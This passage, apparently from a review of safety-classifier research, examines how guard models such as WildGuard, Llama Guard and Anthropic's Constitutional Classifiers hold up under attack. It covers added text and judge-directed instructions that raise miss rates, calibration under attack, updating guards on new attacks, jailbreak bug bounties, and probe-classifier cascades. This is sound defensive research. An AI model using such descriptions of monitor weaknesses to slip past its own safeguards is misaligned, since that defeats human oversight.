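| ShieldGemma 9B | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4% | 2% | 28% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 100% |

Each of the 50 harmful replies accounts for two percentage points, so small differences mean little, but the large ones are hard to dismiss. WildGuard was the best judge on the original replies and the worst on those with added text, calling all 100 safe. The HarmBench classifier looks fairly robust in the table, but its miss rate rose to 94% when the researchers made one of the additions much longer. A ranking based on ordinary test data may therefore be a poor guide to which classifier will stay accurate under attack.

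One of the additions, an instruction addressed to the judge, raised the miss rates of the four fine-tuned judges by two points at most. The same instruction succeeded against a general-purpose judge with 8 billion parameters, and Eiras and colleagues suggest that such judges may be even more vulnerable than fine-tuned ones. Training seems to help against direct instructions, although Llama Guard 2's behaviour in *Rapid Response* shows that it doesn't always work. Training helps less when the added text only makes the reply look different from the guard's training data.

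### Confidence under attack

A classifier can keep giving correct verdicts under attack while its confidence scores become misleading. In 2024, Liu and colleagues tested guard models on a fixed set of user messages generated by several attack methods. WildGuard had the highest F1, 92.8%, but its expected calibration error (ECE) was 34.9%.

Those two figures imply that most of the calibration error was underconfidence. With an F1 of 92.8%, at most 13.4% of the verdicts can have been wrong. Overconfidence can't add more to the ECE than the share of wrong verdicts, so at least 21.5 of the 34.9 points must come from verdicts that were right more often than their confidence implied. WildGuard therefore probably scored many attacks close to 0.5, but still on the correct side of it.

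A filter for rare harm usually needs a high threshold. A guard that scores most attacks at 0.6 catches them at a threshold of 0.5 but misses them at 0.9. If a developer picks the threshold using ordinary harmful messages, the filter's recall on attacks could be much lower than the developer would expect from its F1 score. Developers therefore have to measure recall on attacks at the threshold the filter will use.

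The guards' ECE was generally higher for attacked requests than for the replies to them. Liu and colleagues suggest that attacks distort the request more than the reply. How well a guard judges replies also depends on which chatbot wrote them. Llama Guard 3's F1 ranged from 60.0% on replies from Llama 2 to 91.2% on replies from Starling, another open model.

### Learning from new attacks

When a new attack appears, a developer can add examples of it to the classifier's prompt or train the classifier on them. Peng and colleagues compared these two responses in 2024, using Llama Guard 2 to screen requests to three chatbots. Llama Guard 2 was already trained to classify unsafe content, so the few-shot results may differ for a general-purpose model.

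The experiments assumed that the developer had seen only a few successful attacks from each of six strategies. A language model then wrote up to 1,000 variations per strategy. The few-shot guard's prompt included the five attacks most similar to each incoming message. The fine-tuned guard was trained on all the attacks and variations, plus an equal number of harmless messages. The test attacks were fixed, but one set used unseen variants of the strategies.

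With one example of each attack strategy, fine-tuning cut the success rate of familiar attacks by 99.6% on average, and of unseen variants by 93.6%. Few-shot prompting also reduced both rates, and it blocked unseen variants better than filters built from text patterns. But fine-tuning worked better for any given number of observed attacks. It also had the smallest effect on harmless messages, partly because its threshold was reset to keep the refusal rate constant.

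The fine-tuned guard saw thousands of examples and the few-shot guard saw five at a time, so the comparison doesn't show that training uses the same information better. Attacks on the fine-tuned guard succeeded 12% of the time without generated variations and about 1.3% with the full set. The few-shot prompts were also probably not the best possible, since all five exemplars were attacks. Exemplars that share a single label worked badly in other experiments, so a balanced prompt might have done better.

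Later work supports updating a guard. In *AdaptiveGuard* (2025), Llama Guard models trained on newly detected attacks reached their best detection rate after 4 to 44 update steps, with a median of 4. The fixed test used 50 held-out harmful prompts for each kind of attack and compared updated guards with guards that received no updates, not with few-shot ones.

The closest thing to a replication of the few-shot comparison is Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025). The researchers fine-tuned Claude 3.5 Haiku to block information about chemical weapons, using synthetic examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden topics. They compared it with three prompted classifiers based on the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet: one zero-shot, one that reasoned before classifying, and one with 32 examples from the training data.

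On a fixed set of attacks that included styles absent from training, the fine-tuned classifiers blocked more attacks than any of the prompted versions. With them, the chatbot refused over 95% of the attacks, compared with 14% without a classifier. They also added the fewest refusals on real traffic, 0.38 percentage points, and cost the least to run, at 23.7% of the chatbot's own running cost. Much of the cost advantage comes from their smaller base model, which also makes their robustness more impressive. However, the team chose the classifiers' thresholds using its own attack dataset.

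#### Whether robustness carries over

A developer can't train on every attack, so it matters how far the benefit of training extends to new ones. Martin and Roger trained Qwen3 models on harmful requests about computer crime. In some of these, the user's message contained manipulations designed to mislead the classifier. They then tested the models on logs of AI agents at work, with similar manipulations in the agent's own messages. All the prompts were zero-shot.

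The untrained model was very vulnerable to the manipulations. Training on manipulated examples made it more robust, even though the subject and the position of the manipulation were different in the test. With a good learning rate, ordinary training on computer crime came close to the same robustness without any manipulated examples, but including them gave good results over a wider range of learning rates. The test attacks were fixed and similar in style to those used in training, so the experiment shows transfer to a new setting but not to a new kind of attack.

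### Tests against adaptive attackers

Sharma and colleagues also ran an adaptive test, inviting 405 people to a bug bounty that offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single attack method that gets detailed answers to nearly all of a set of forbidden questions. About 183 people actively participated, spending an estimated 3,000 hours or more in total attacking a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet guarded by fine-tuned classifiers.

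None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model. The most successful participants mostly exploited weaknesses in the automated grading of their answers instead of defeating the classifiers. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, too much for it to be deployable. That study tested the later version, which added few refusals, only against fixed attacks. Anthropic had previously asked outside testers to attack prompted classifiers too, but the bounty covered only fine-tuned ones.

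*Constitutional Classifiers++* (January 2026) reports adaptive tests of systems with much lower refusal rates. Testers tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The paper counts an attack as high-risk if it gets more than five answers with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. All the classifiers were fine-tuned, and the last system also uses a probe.

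| System | High-risk attacks found | Test queries | Attacks per million queries | Production traffic refused | Relative compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and replies | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier that reads both together | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

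The second system's classifier reads each reply together with the request that produced it. This makes the classifier harder to mislead, because a reply can look harmless by itself but harmful next to the request. The last two systems are cascades, which reduce the compute needed. In the final one, a first-stage probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the system refuses about 500 of every million production queries.

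The number of successful attacks is too small to rank the systems with confidence. At the first system's rate, 198,000 queries would yield 3.7 high-risk attacks on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The chatbot protected by the classifiers, the questions and the rewards also changed between some of the tests. The evidence for the fall in cost and the low refusal rates is much clearer than the evidence for the improvement in robustness.

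#### Probes and classifiers together

The same paper compares the components on a fixed set of about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attackers, none of whom had contributed to the training data. The researchers set every threshold to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. A linear probe on all the layers of Claude Sonnet 4 let through about 1.4% of attacks. It did better than the smaller of two fine-tuned classifiers and almost as well as the larger one, based on Claude Haiku 4.5. The probe needed almost no extra computation, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests.

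Combining the probe with the Haiku classifier worked better than either alone, and better than combining the two classifiers. The probe's scores were less closely correlated with the Haiku classifier's than the two classifiers' scores were with each other. The researchers tuned the weights on the test set, which flatters the result slightly, but equal weights did nearly as well. The production system uses

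$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

Suppose an attack lowers the classifier's logit to −2, so the classifier alone would label the exchange safe, but the probe's logit is 4. The combined logit is 1.3, so the system still flags the exchange at a threshold of 0.5. An attacker has to mislead both components at once or get past the probe in the first stage.

*Activation Monitoring* also found that probes and text classifiers make uncorrelated errors, and that probes were more robust at every level of attacker access it tested. This robustness supports the argument that a probe is harder to manipulate with persuasive text than a model that reads instructions. The adaptive tests in *Constitutional Classifiers++* covered the whole production system, so they don't show how well its probe would have resisted attack on its own.

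Even the strongest results depend on who is attacking. No participant in the bounty for the third system in the table found a jailbreak that got the system to answer every question in full detail, but expert testers outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for it after substantial effort, using automated tools.
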